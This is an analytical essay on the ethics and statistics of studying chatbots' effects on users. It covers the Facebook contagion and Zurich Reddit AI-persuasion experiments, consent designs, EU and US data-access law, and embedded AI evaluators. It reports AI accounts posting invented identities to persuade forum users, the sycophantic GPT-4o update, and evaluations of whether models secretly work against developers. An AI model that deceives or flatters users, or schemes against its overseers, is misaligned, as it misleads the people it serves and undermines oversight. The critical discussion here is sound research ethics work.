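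Companies could combine log analysis with random assignment in the same way to test new models. Suppose Anthropic gave random users a version of Claude designed to encourage fewer delusions, and wanted to detect a one-fifth fall in severe reality distortion potential, from 0.076% to about 0.061% of conversations. With a perfect classifier and one conversation per user, it would need about 464,000 conversations per group for 80% power. With the error rates in the worked example, it would need about 1.35 million per group, because false alarms would obscure the difference. It would also have to audit both groups, in case the classifier flagged the new version less often only because it sounded less emphatic.

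## Consent in the Facebook and Reddit experiments

Chat logs record what people told a chatbot, but measuring how the chatbot affected them usually requires random assignment. Companies can randomly assign users without asking them, and two field experiments run without participants' specific consent, one on Facebook and one on Reddit, caused an outcry. Facebook changed which posts people saw, while the Reddit researchers used AI accounts that posted invented life stories. A company can test whether an update makes its users lonelier without this kind of deception, so the objections to each experiment should be considered separately.

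### Hiding posts on Facebook

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the News Feed, the page where users see what their friends have written. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports this experiment on 689,003 people, which tested whether emotions spread through text alone. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a list. One random group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user viewed the feed, each post of the targeted type had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user, but it stayed on the friend's own page. Two comparison groups lost a similar share of posts chosen at random, so seeing fewer posts overall could not explain the results.

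The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. The table shows how the percentage of such words changed.

| What Facebook hid | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | −0.1 points (0.02 SD) | +0.04 points |
| Negative posts | +0.06 points (0.008 SD) | −0.07 points (0.02 SD) |

The largest of these effects was a drop of one positive word per thousand. About 155,000 people per group posted that week, enough to detect an effect of 0.01 SD with 80% power. Kramer and colleagues report the smallest effect as 0.001 SD, probably a misprint for 0.01, the size their test statistic implies.

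Written words are also only a proxy for mood. People whose friends seem less cheerful may keep good news to themselves out of tact, and software that counts positive words scores "not happy" as positive. The experiment is good evidence that Facebook slightly changed what people wrote, but weaker evidence that it changed how they felt.

Kramer and colleagues argued that tiny effects matter on a network as large as Facebook, where even the smallest would alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Anyone who accepts this can't also excuse the lack of consent by saying the effects were too small to matter.

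The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. They reasoned that software had counted the words and no researcher had read any posts. This may justify analysing people's posts, but it is irrelevant to hiding friends' posts from them to see whether their mood changes.

Two of the three researchers had been at Cornell University, whose ethics board decided that it did not need to review the study. Cornell said in a statement, quoted in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that Hancock, one of the two, had seen only the results. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal PNAS, had understood from the researchers that the board had approved their use of a "pre-existing dataset", according to Retraction Watch, a site that reports on problems in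 published research. But the paper credits all three researchers with designing the study. If that is right, the data did not exist before the Cornell researchers became involved, and the board's reason for not reviewing the study is weak.

Critics objected mainly to the lack of specific consent and of meaningful independent review, as Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* recounts. The journal did not retract the paper, but its editor-in-chief, Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma noted that US research rules did not bind Facebook as a private company, but was concerned that it may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

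### AI accounts on r/changemyview

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich replied to posts there with comments written by language models, without telling anyone. They informed the moderators in March, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025 in a statement available in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025).

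Many of the AI accounts made up personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, so a person presumably approved these stories. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity.

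According to their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received a profile of the post's author, in which another model had guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In every condition, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and a model picked the best. In the profiling prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had consented and donated their data (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

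The researchers submitted a project of four studies to their faculty's ethics committee in April 2024, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. Their draft nonetheless described the study as approved by the committee. The moderators also say that the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had considered to personalised ones without consulting it again.

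The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the committee said it would consult online communities before such experiments in future. The university at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights were important. After Reddit said it would make formal legal demands, the university announced that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish.

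### How far the unpublished result can be used

The draft reports these rates of persuasion:

| Who wrote the comment | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with the author's profile | 18% |
| AI with the post only | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. But they randomised only among the AI conditions. Human users chose which posts to answer, and their comments are concentrated on popular posts, where each comment is less likely to earn a delta. Suppose one post attracts 5 human comments and another 95, and each post's author awards one delta. The human rate is 2%. Someone of average persuasiveness who answered each post once would expect a rate of about 10%, because half of their comments would be on the quiet post. The AI accounts mostly posted one comment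 per thread, so a large part of their advantage could have arisen this way. The researchers also compared the AI with individual users who commented often, but those users chose their posts too.

The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered because someone later deleted them. If the three groups were similar in size, their comments on the other 478 posts earned about 70 deltas. Deletion alone doesn't explain the gap between the AI and human rates, because even if none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI rate would be about 6.6%, still more than double the human rate.

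The profiles made almost no difference. With about 159 posts in each group, the comparison could reliably have detected only a large improvement, from 17% to about 30%. The researchers inferred people's ethnicity and politics without permission for a comparison that was unlikely to detect a modest effect.

The draft is reasonable evidence that unsuspecting people on a real forum award deltas to AI comments. It doesn't show how much more persuasive AI is than people, or whether good arguments or false testimony earned the deltas, since a reader may have been persuaded by the story of an invented rape survivor. It also has not been peer reviewed. Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis is easier to rely on because it concerns what the accounts wrote, which anyone can check in the released comments.

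The moderators also argued that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to do the same. That is a serious argument, but the draft had already spread online. Withholding the paper leaves its headline figure in circulation without the data or peer review that might correct it.

### The A/B illusion

Facebook changes its News Feed without asking users, and OpenAI didn't ask users before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update to everyone. If OpenAI had instead given the update to a random half of its users for a month and surveyed both halves, fewer people would have received the flattering model and the company would have learned more about its effects. Yet critics might have accused it of experimenting on people. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to judge a comparison of two practices more harshly than imposing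 either one on everybody, even if nobody knows which is better. In lecture slides titled *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) argues that organisations able to randomise are often ethically obliged to experiment, because they would otherwise impose policies whose effects they don't know.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Each participant rated a director who used posters, one who used badges, or one who ran an experiment to compare the two. People often considered the experiment less appropriate than either policy.

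Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (*Experimentation Aversion*, 2019) replied that comparing averages can create this result. If 30% of people object to a warm chatbot and a different 30% object to a cold one, 60% will object to a test that includes both, even if nobody minds testing. The fair comparison is between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes less. When the researchers estimated this comparison for seven of the nine scenarios, people rated the experiment no lower than the policy they liked less. The researchers thought the hospital scenario had a different flaw, because only the director who experimented seemed to withhold a potentially life-saving reminder for no reason.

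Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked the same people to rate each of the two policies and the experiment. Many objected to the experiment while approving of both policies. This answers the point about averages, but not the complaint about how the scenarios were worded. Some people probably do dislike experiments as such, but it is still uncertain how many, and surveys can't settle whether they are right.

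Meyer's argument is strongest when a company would otherwise release the change to everyone, because a test then exposes fewer people to it. It doesn't support the Zurich researchers, because nobody was otherwise planning to post on the forum as invented rape survivors. Facebook's case is less clear. The company has to choose which posts to show, but it might not have hidden positive posts if it hadn't wanted to see how people reacted.

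Another reason to treat research differently from an ordinary release is that researchers may knowingly expose people to something they suspect is harmful. A company usually releases an update because it expects people to benefit, but a researcher may give people a flattering chatbot because she suspects that it makes them dependent. The difference is not always clear in practice, as some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its launch.

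Deception is a separate wrong. A company can assign users to two honest versions of a chatbot without deceiving anyone, but the Zurich researchers posted from accounts with false identities. This deceived everyone reading the thread, so even consent from the original posters would not have been enough. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025)).

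Research may also not benefit the people it studies. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service, so participants must know the risks even when they are low. Users have a direct interest in learning which version of their chatbot is better for them, but they have less to gain from a study of how easily propagandists could sway them, although society may badly need the answer.

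Requiring companies to justify risky releases as carefully as researchers must justify experiments could also remove the inconsistency Meyer identifies.

### When US rules allow a waiver

The US rules on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, let an ethics board waive consent if it finds that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
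- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research without it in that form;
- the waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare; and
- where appropriate, participants will receive relevant information afterwards.

Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or routine examinations. The rules cover research that federal agencies conduct or support, and many universities apply them more widely. These rules generally don't bind a university in Switzerland or a company that tests its own product with its own money.

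Facebook's study might have qualified for a waiver of consent if a review board had considered it and Facebook had told participants afterwards. The Zurich study would have been less likely to qualify. The moderators say they would have refused permission, but a likely refusal doesn't make it impracticable to ask. Profiling people and lying to them about sexual violence also affects their rights, even if it doesn't upset them.

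Minimal risk is an awkward standard for diffuse harm because it concerns the risk to each participant. A board could reasonably call a 0.1 SD rise in loneliness minimal. But if 5% of people are already above a dangerous level of loneliness, that rise would push about 18 more people over it in a group of 1,570, and about 11,000 more in a group of a million. Boards should therefore also ask how many people a study needs. Facebook could have detected its two main effects with a quarter of the people it used, or about 39,000 who posted in each of four groups, though it could not have known the size of the effects in advance.

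### Consent designs and the biases they introduce

Researchers have several options between asking permission for each experiment and asking for none. Each protects people at some cost to the evidence.

| Design | Protection | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in panel | Only volunteers take part | Volunteers may react differently from other users |
| General consent with later notice | Users agree to a type of test and learn the details afterwards | People harmed by the test may withdraw their data |
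| Debriefing | Researchers correct false impressions | The correction changes any later effects |
| Randomising only towards the safer version | Nobody gets a version thought riskier than the current one | The test measures the effect of switching, not of starting |
| Stopping rule | The trial ends if harm passes a set limit | Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the effect |
| Excluding minors and people in crisis | Those most at risk stay out | The trial underestimates harm in the whole population |

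An estimate from a panel of volunteers can be accurate for its members but wrong for other users. Suppose 10% of users join, and a new version raises loneliness by 0.02 SD among them but by 0.11 SD among the rest. The update would look nearly harmless in the panel, while the average effect across all users is about 0.10 SD. Volunteers also know that researchers are watching them, but consent doesn't require revealing every detail. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), all participants consented to a study of conversations, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

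With general consent, a user might agree once to tests that could affect her mood, on condition that the company tells her within three months what it tested. She wouldn't know which version she had, so she would be less likely to give the answers the company hoped for. But if people can withdraw their data after being told, the results may understate the harm. For example, if a new version makes 1% of users miserable and half of them withdraw their data on learning why, about half of the harm disappears from the results. The company should at least publish the number of withdrawals from each group, since a large difference would be a warning sign.

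Debriefing suits short experiments better than long ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes studies in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories. The researchers warned people beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone who had heard the false claims received a correction before leaving. Correcting them was right, but it means the studies can't show how long the beliefs would have lasted otherwise. To study a harm that takes six months to appear, a researcher would have to leave people misled for that long.

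A company could randomise only towards the safer version, for example by giving a random half of users a less sycophantic model and leaving the rest with the current one. This is the easiest design to defend without specific consent, provided the company is right about which version is safer. Some users may be attached to the old model, and their distress at losing it could hide a benefit that takes longer to appear. The design also can't test a new model that the company suspects is worse.

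Stopping rules need a stricter statistical threshold than a single test at the end does. If researchers check for harm five times at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each check brings that chance back to 5%, but makes real harm harder to detect. A trial is also more likely to stop when chance has made the harm look large, so results from trials stopped early tend to exaggerate it. For slow harms, the rule may have to rely on surrogates such as alarming conversations, and a trial could finish before the harm appears.

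Excluding vulnerable people from a trial changes the measured rate of harm, even if most harm occurs among everyone else. In the earlier example of fragile users, a trial that left them out would measure a rate of 0.2% instead of the true 0.248%, and miss a fifth of the harm.

A company should decide whom to exclude using information from before the test. If it removes people who enter a crisis during the test, and the new version causes some of those crises, it loses evidence of the harm it is looking for. Anyone who gets into trouble during the test should be moved to a safer version or directed to help, but still counted in the group they were randomly assigned to. Screening every reply, as the researchers did in the UK trial of AI advice, protects people without removing them, but it also makes the chatbot safer than the one the public uses.

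For most updates, the best compromise is probably to get general consent, notify people later, and randomise towards the version that seems safer. If researchers suspect a version is harmful and can only find out by exposing people to it, they should use informed volunteers and accept that the result may not apply to everyone.

### Studying conversations that already exist

Analysing logs exposes nobody to a new risk from the chatbot, because the conversations have already happened. The danger is that someone will read or leak them, or infer things from them that the user never meant to reveal. The r/changemyview moderators made a similar distinction, telling Retraction Watch that they were happy to give researchers data but would not accept researchers manipulating their members. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. Testing on a copy avoids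 manipulating the people who wrote the posts, but it can't show whether an AI's argument would have changed the original poster's mind.

US rules often allow researchers to study existing records without consent if the information is public or if they record it in a way that doesn't identify anyone. Extending this to data from an experiment that the same researchers helped to design, as in the Facebook study, would be a mistake, because removing names afterwards doesn't change the fact that the experiment showed some people fewer of their friends' happy posts.

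Even research on public posts can cause disputes. Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and her colleagues retracted a study of Reddit posts after complaints, and apologised for distressing the community. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025) cites a 2021 review which found that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned ethical review. People who confide in a chatbot have a stronger claim to privacy than people who post on a forum, because they didn't choose to share what they wrote with other people.

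The level of consent needed for analysing chat logs should depend on what researchers do with the conversations. If they count how often a chatbot encourages a delusion, using software such as Anthropic's Clio that shows them only group summaries, they learn little about any one user. They learn far more if they link a person's conversations over a year or guess her politics from them. The Zurich researchers' profiling of Reddit users would have been intrusive even if no AI account had replied to them.

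## Who gets the data and who runs the studies

To find out whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier, researchers need data on how people use it and, ideally, the ability to assign versions of it at random. OpenAI controls both. Outside researchers can ask the company for permission, use a legal right to data, or recruit users and work with whatever those users can supply. The best studies require permission, which OpenAI can refuse or grant with conditions. European law may soon give researchers access to some of ChatGPT's records, but it doesn't let them require OpenAI to run an experiment.

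### An election study inside Facebook

The fullest collaboration between a platform and academics took place in social media. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the founders of Social Science One, an initiative for partnerships between industry and academics, recommended Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker to Meta. The two professors then recruited fellow members of the initiative.

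The journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) reported that Facebook would cover the participants' costs but not pay the researchers, who could publish without its approval. But the company's employees also worked on the studies and handled the raw data, which the academics could not inspect directly.

In one experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 US election, while a comparison group kept the usual feed ranked by an algorithm. The researchers had hypothesised, among other things, that chronological order would reduce polarisation over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press's *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, but they found no significant reduction. Another experiment removed posts that other users had reshared. This didn't reduce polarisation either, and people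 ended up knowing less about politics, as Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) emphasises. The academics' own announcement, CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), concludes that the algorithms strongly influenced what people experienced on the platforms, but that changing them did not sway political attitudes.

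Like the trials that paid individuals to leave Facebook, these experiments could not detect an effect on politics that reached everyone.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed Meta's 2020 US election research partnership with academics and assessed it in *Science* in 2023. He found the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but did not consider the project a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta" (quoted in Tech Policy Press's *Examining the Meta 2020 US election research partnership*).

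Wagner was concerned about who set the agenda. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no large effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Wagner noted that this could look like an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring. He did not accuse Meta of suppressing results. He and several of the researchers told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research.

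The choice of questions can mislead the public even though the order of publication doesn't bias any single estimate. Suppose a chatbot company has privately found that a new model makes people more dependent but no lonelier, and then invites academics to study loneliness. Even a flawless study would give the public the wrong impression of the model.

The project was also slow. The researchers had planned to release results in the summer of 2021, but the first four papers appeared in July 2023, partly because sorting the data took longer than they expected. A chatbot study with a similar delay might describe a product that no longer exists. For example, OpenAI retired GPT-4o 21 months after releasing it in May 2024.

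### When the company changes the product during a study

In November 2020, partway through the feed experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's ranking algorithm to rank untrustworthy election news lower, Courthouse News reports. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, criticise Guess and colleagues for not accounting for these changes. The changes reduced misinformation in the comparison group, which may have led readers to conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from it better than a chronological feed does. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%.

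A cut of that size matters but may not reverse the result. Guess and colleagues found about 69% more content from untrustworthy sources in the chronological feed than in the ranked one, or 169 such posts for every 100 in the ranked feed. Without a 24% cut, the ranked feed would have had about 132, and the gap would shrink from 69% to 28%. It would take a cut of about 41% to account for the whole gap. This rough calculation assumes that the changes lasted throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. The 24% figure is also uncertain, because nobody randomised the emergency changes and people may have shared different things after the election.

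Guess and colleagues' random assignment still gives a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were in late 2020, but it would be a mistake to apply the result to ordinary months.

Trials of chatbots face the same danger. If OpenAI made its standard model less sycophantic halfway through a comparison with a warmer one, the result would not accurately measure the difference between them either before or after the change. Researchers would need a dated record of every change, and preferably a promise from OpenAI to leave both models unchanged until the trial ended. Tech Policy Press's *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* argues that Meta should not be the one to decide when and to whom it discloses such changes.

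### What European law opens up

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT had become a "very large online search engine" under the Act. It is the first AI chatbot to be designated this way, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. By January 2027 OpenAI must begin to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including risks to users' mental well-being. An outside auditor must check its compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of global revenue.

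Article 40 of the Act covers access for researchers. A supplementary regulation, the delegated act, took effect on 29 October 2025 and set out the procedure:

1. **Application.** The researcher consults the company's description of the data it holds and applies through an EU portal to a national regulator. For ChatGPT, the deciding regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's European company is based there.
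2. **Vetting.** The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the work, discloses the funding, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The study must concern a systemic risk, and the data must be necessary for it.
3. **Request.** If the application passes, the regulator orders the company to provide the data by a set date. For sensitive data it can require the researcher to work in a secure environment.
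4. **Objection.** The company has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator then decides.

The delegated act lists A/B test results as an example of data that researchers can request. A researcher could therefore ask for results like those OpenAI had before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, rather than wait for employees to describe them to a newspaper.

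It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the right covers. The designation rests on the search function, which only some of ChatGPT's EU users use (159.1 million a month), according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce may never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems where applicable, but this does not settle whether the chat function is covered. If it is not, researchers may have no right to the data that bears most directly on loneliness and dependence.

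Article 40 also lets unvetted researchers collect publicly accessible data from a service. This is useful on Reddit, where strangers can read most posts, but will be much less useful for ChatGPT, where people talk in private.

Article 40 does not let researchers assign users to versions, add a questionnaire or create a holdout group. It covers only disclosure, so if OpenAI has never measured loneliness, it can truthfully answer that it has no such data. A company could even avoid awkward requests by not measuring the outcome. The duty to assess risks counteracts this a little, because the Commission or an auditor can ask for the evidence behind a company's claim that an update did not harm users.

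Disclosure can still support good causal research. If OpenAI staggered a release and disclosed the dates, researchers could study its effects as economists studied Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges, but OpenAI decides whether to release in stages.

### What American regulators will learn

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must report how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

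These counts will be hard to interpret. Suppose 20,000 of a company's users become suicidal each year, and its classifier detects half of them in the first year and three-quarters in the second. Referrals rise from 10,000 to 15,000, so the company looks more dangerous even though its users are no worse off. A careless company with a poor classifier would report the fewest referrals. The counts would be more meaningful if operators also reported their number of users and their classifiers' error rates, but the law doesn't require this. It also doesn't require any figures on loneliness or dependence.

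The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked broader questions in September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor their companion chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand such reports without accusing a company of breaking the law. Like Article 40, this power covers only disclosure. The answers could show which outcomes companies track and what their internal tests have found, but the public may wait a long time for them. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

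### Working without the companies

Users can download their chat histories and give them to researchers. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore of Stanford and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Whole histories let researchers follow a delusion as it develops, which Anthropic could not do when it rated each conversation separately. Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were both more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or they may only come up once a conversation has become long and strange.

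A sample chosen because of harm can't show how common the harm is. Even an open appeal for chat histories would produce a misleading sample. Suppose one user in 1,000 has had a delusional conversation, and 5% of those users donate their histories, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, 50 affected people and 999 others would donate. Nearly 5% of the donors would have had a delusional conversation, about 48 times the true rate.

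Other people would be missing from the donated histories. A man who still believes that ChatGPT has revealed a conspiracy to him has no reason to report a delusion, and the history of someone who has died can't be donated unless relatives find the account. People may also delete their most embarrassing conversations before donating. Donated histories are therefore better for working out how harm develops than for estimating how common it is. Asking a random sample of users to donate, and recording how many refuse, would at least show how much might be missing.

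Browser extensions let outside researchers run some randomised experiments without needing the platform's agreement. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for a ten-day experiment during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their extension intercepted the feed before it appeared on the screen, and a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic acts. The extension then moved those posts up or down for randomly chosen users. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder.

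An extension could similarly remove flattery from ChatGPT's replies for a random half of volunteers, but the original replies would remain on OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT would write its next reply as if the user had read the praise, and the conversation would gradually stop making sense. Before each message leaves the browser, the extension could instead add an instruction to answer more plainly. But Kirk and colleagues found that written instructions are a fairly weak way to control a model's manner.

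Such a study would also miss people who use ChatGPT only through its phone app, which a browser extension can't reach. People willing to let academics alter or record their private conversations are probably unusual too, and researchers can't easily include children. An extension might be the best available way to test how a change in style affects ordinary adults who use ChatGPT on a computer, but it would miss lonely teenagers who talk to AI companions on their phones.

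### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with an external auditor or evaluator (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

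Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, a business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

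Anthropic then offered much better terms to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Newer evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, has a limited assignment and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

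OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements it signed with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows what the evaluators at both companies will examine.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Anthropic | Faculty | Model behaviour and safeguards, including attempts to make models misbehave |
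| Anthropic | SecureBio | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

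Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the OpenAI projects but argues that they fall well short of the promised access. They are short pilots with agreed scopes, and none checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These limits matter because the most useful discovery may fall just outside the agreed scope. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies that had signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year.

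None of the announced assignments covers loneliness, emotional dependence or influence on users. METR can't read Anthropic's customer data, so it couldn't repeat the company's study of disempowerment. Transluce's assignment at OpenAI comes closest to covering them, because a review of the alignment tests could reveal that a sycophancy test was missing, as it was before the April 2025 launch. But those tests assess only what models write, so they wouldn't show how users are affected.

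The choice of subjects is understandable, because the companies were under pressure to show that they could control their models after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. The terms are still worth copying for studies of users. An evaluator with METR's publication rights could inspect the list of A/B tests, see which outcomes a company had measured and report whether it had launched a version despite signs of harm. The only customer data it would need are group averages.

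Payment is another difficulty. Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. More than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These are sensible minimum conditions, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee may still hope the company will hire it again.

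### What companies have reason to keep private

Companies have good reasons not to share all their data. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and removing names doesn't make such records anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search records under numbers instead of names, and reporters identified one woman from her searches. A dishonest researcher can also misuse access. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz.

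Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two further reasons for secrecy: malicious people could misuse some of the information, and details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Trade secrets can also be relevant to harm. OpenAI could not have explained why GPT-4o became sycophantic without revealing that it had trained the model on users' thumbs-up ratings, which a competitor might have wanted to know.

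These are strong arguments against releasing raw conversations or training methods, but weak ones against releasing the results of experiments. A company can report that users of a new version scored 0.1 SD higher on loneliness without publishing any messages or explaining how it built the version. Competitors would learn that the company had tested a warmer model, but a short delay before publication would remove most of the advantage they gained from knowing this.

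Even averages can occasionally reveal something about a person, for instance if someone compares the figures for a group before and after one member leaves. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to each published figure, so that the result would be almost as likely whether or not any particular person had taken part. For an average score, one common method adds noise whose typical size is

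noise = range of possible scores ÷ (number of people × ε)

where ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise. Suppose loneliness scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and ε is 1. With 1,570 people in a group, the noise is typically about 0.06 points, while a shift of 0.1 SD is two points. Privacy therefore costs almost nothing in a study of that size. With only 20 people in a group, the noise is typically five points and would hide the shift completely. The privacy argument has most force for small groups of very attached or very ill users. Researchers may have to study them in a secure environment, or with their explicit consent.

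### Dividing the work

No single kind of organisation is well placed to do everything.

| | Reach | Power to randomise | Independence | Cost | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | All their users | Full, within their own products | Lowest | Low per user | Full, but they can stay silent |
| Universities | Hundreds or thousands of volunteers | Over volunteers only | High, unless they need a company's money or data | High per participant | High in their own trials |
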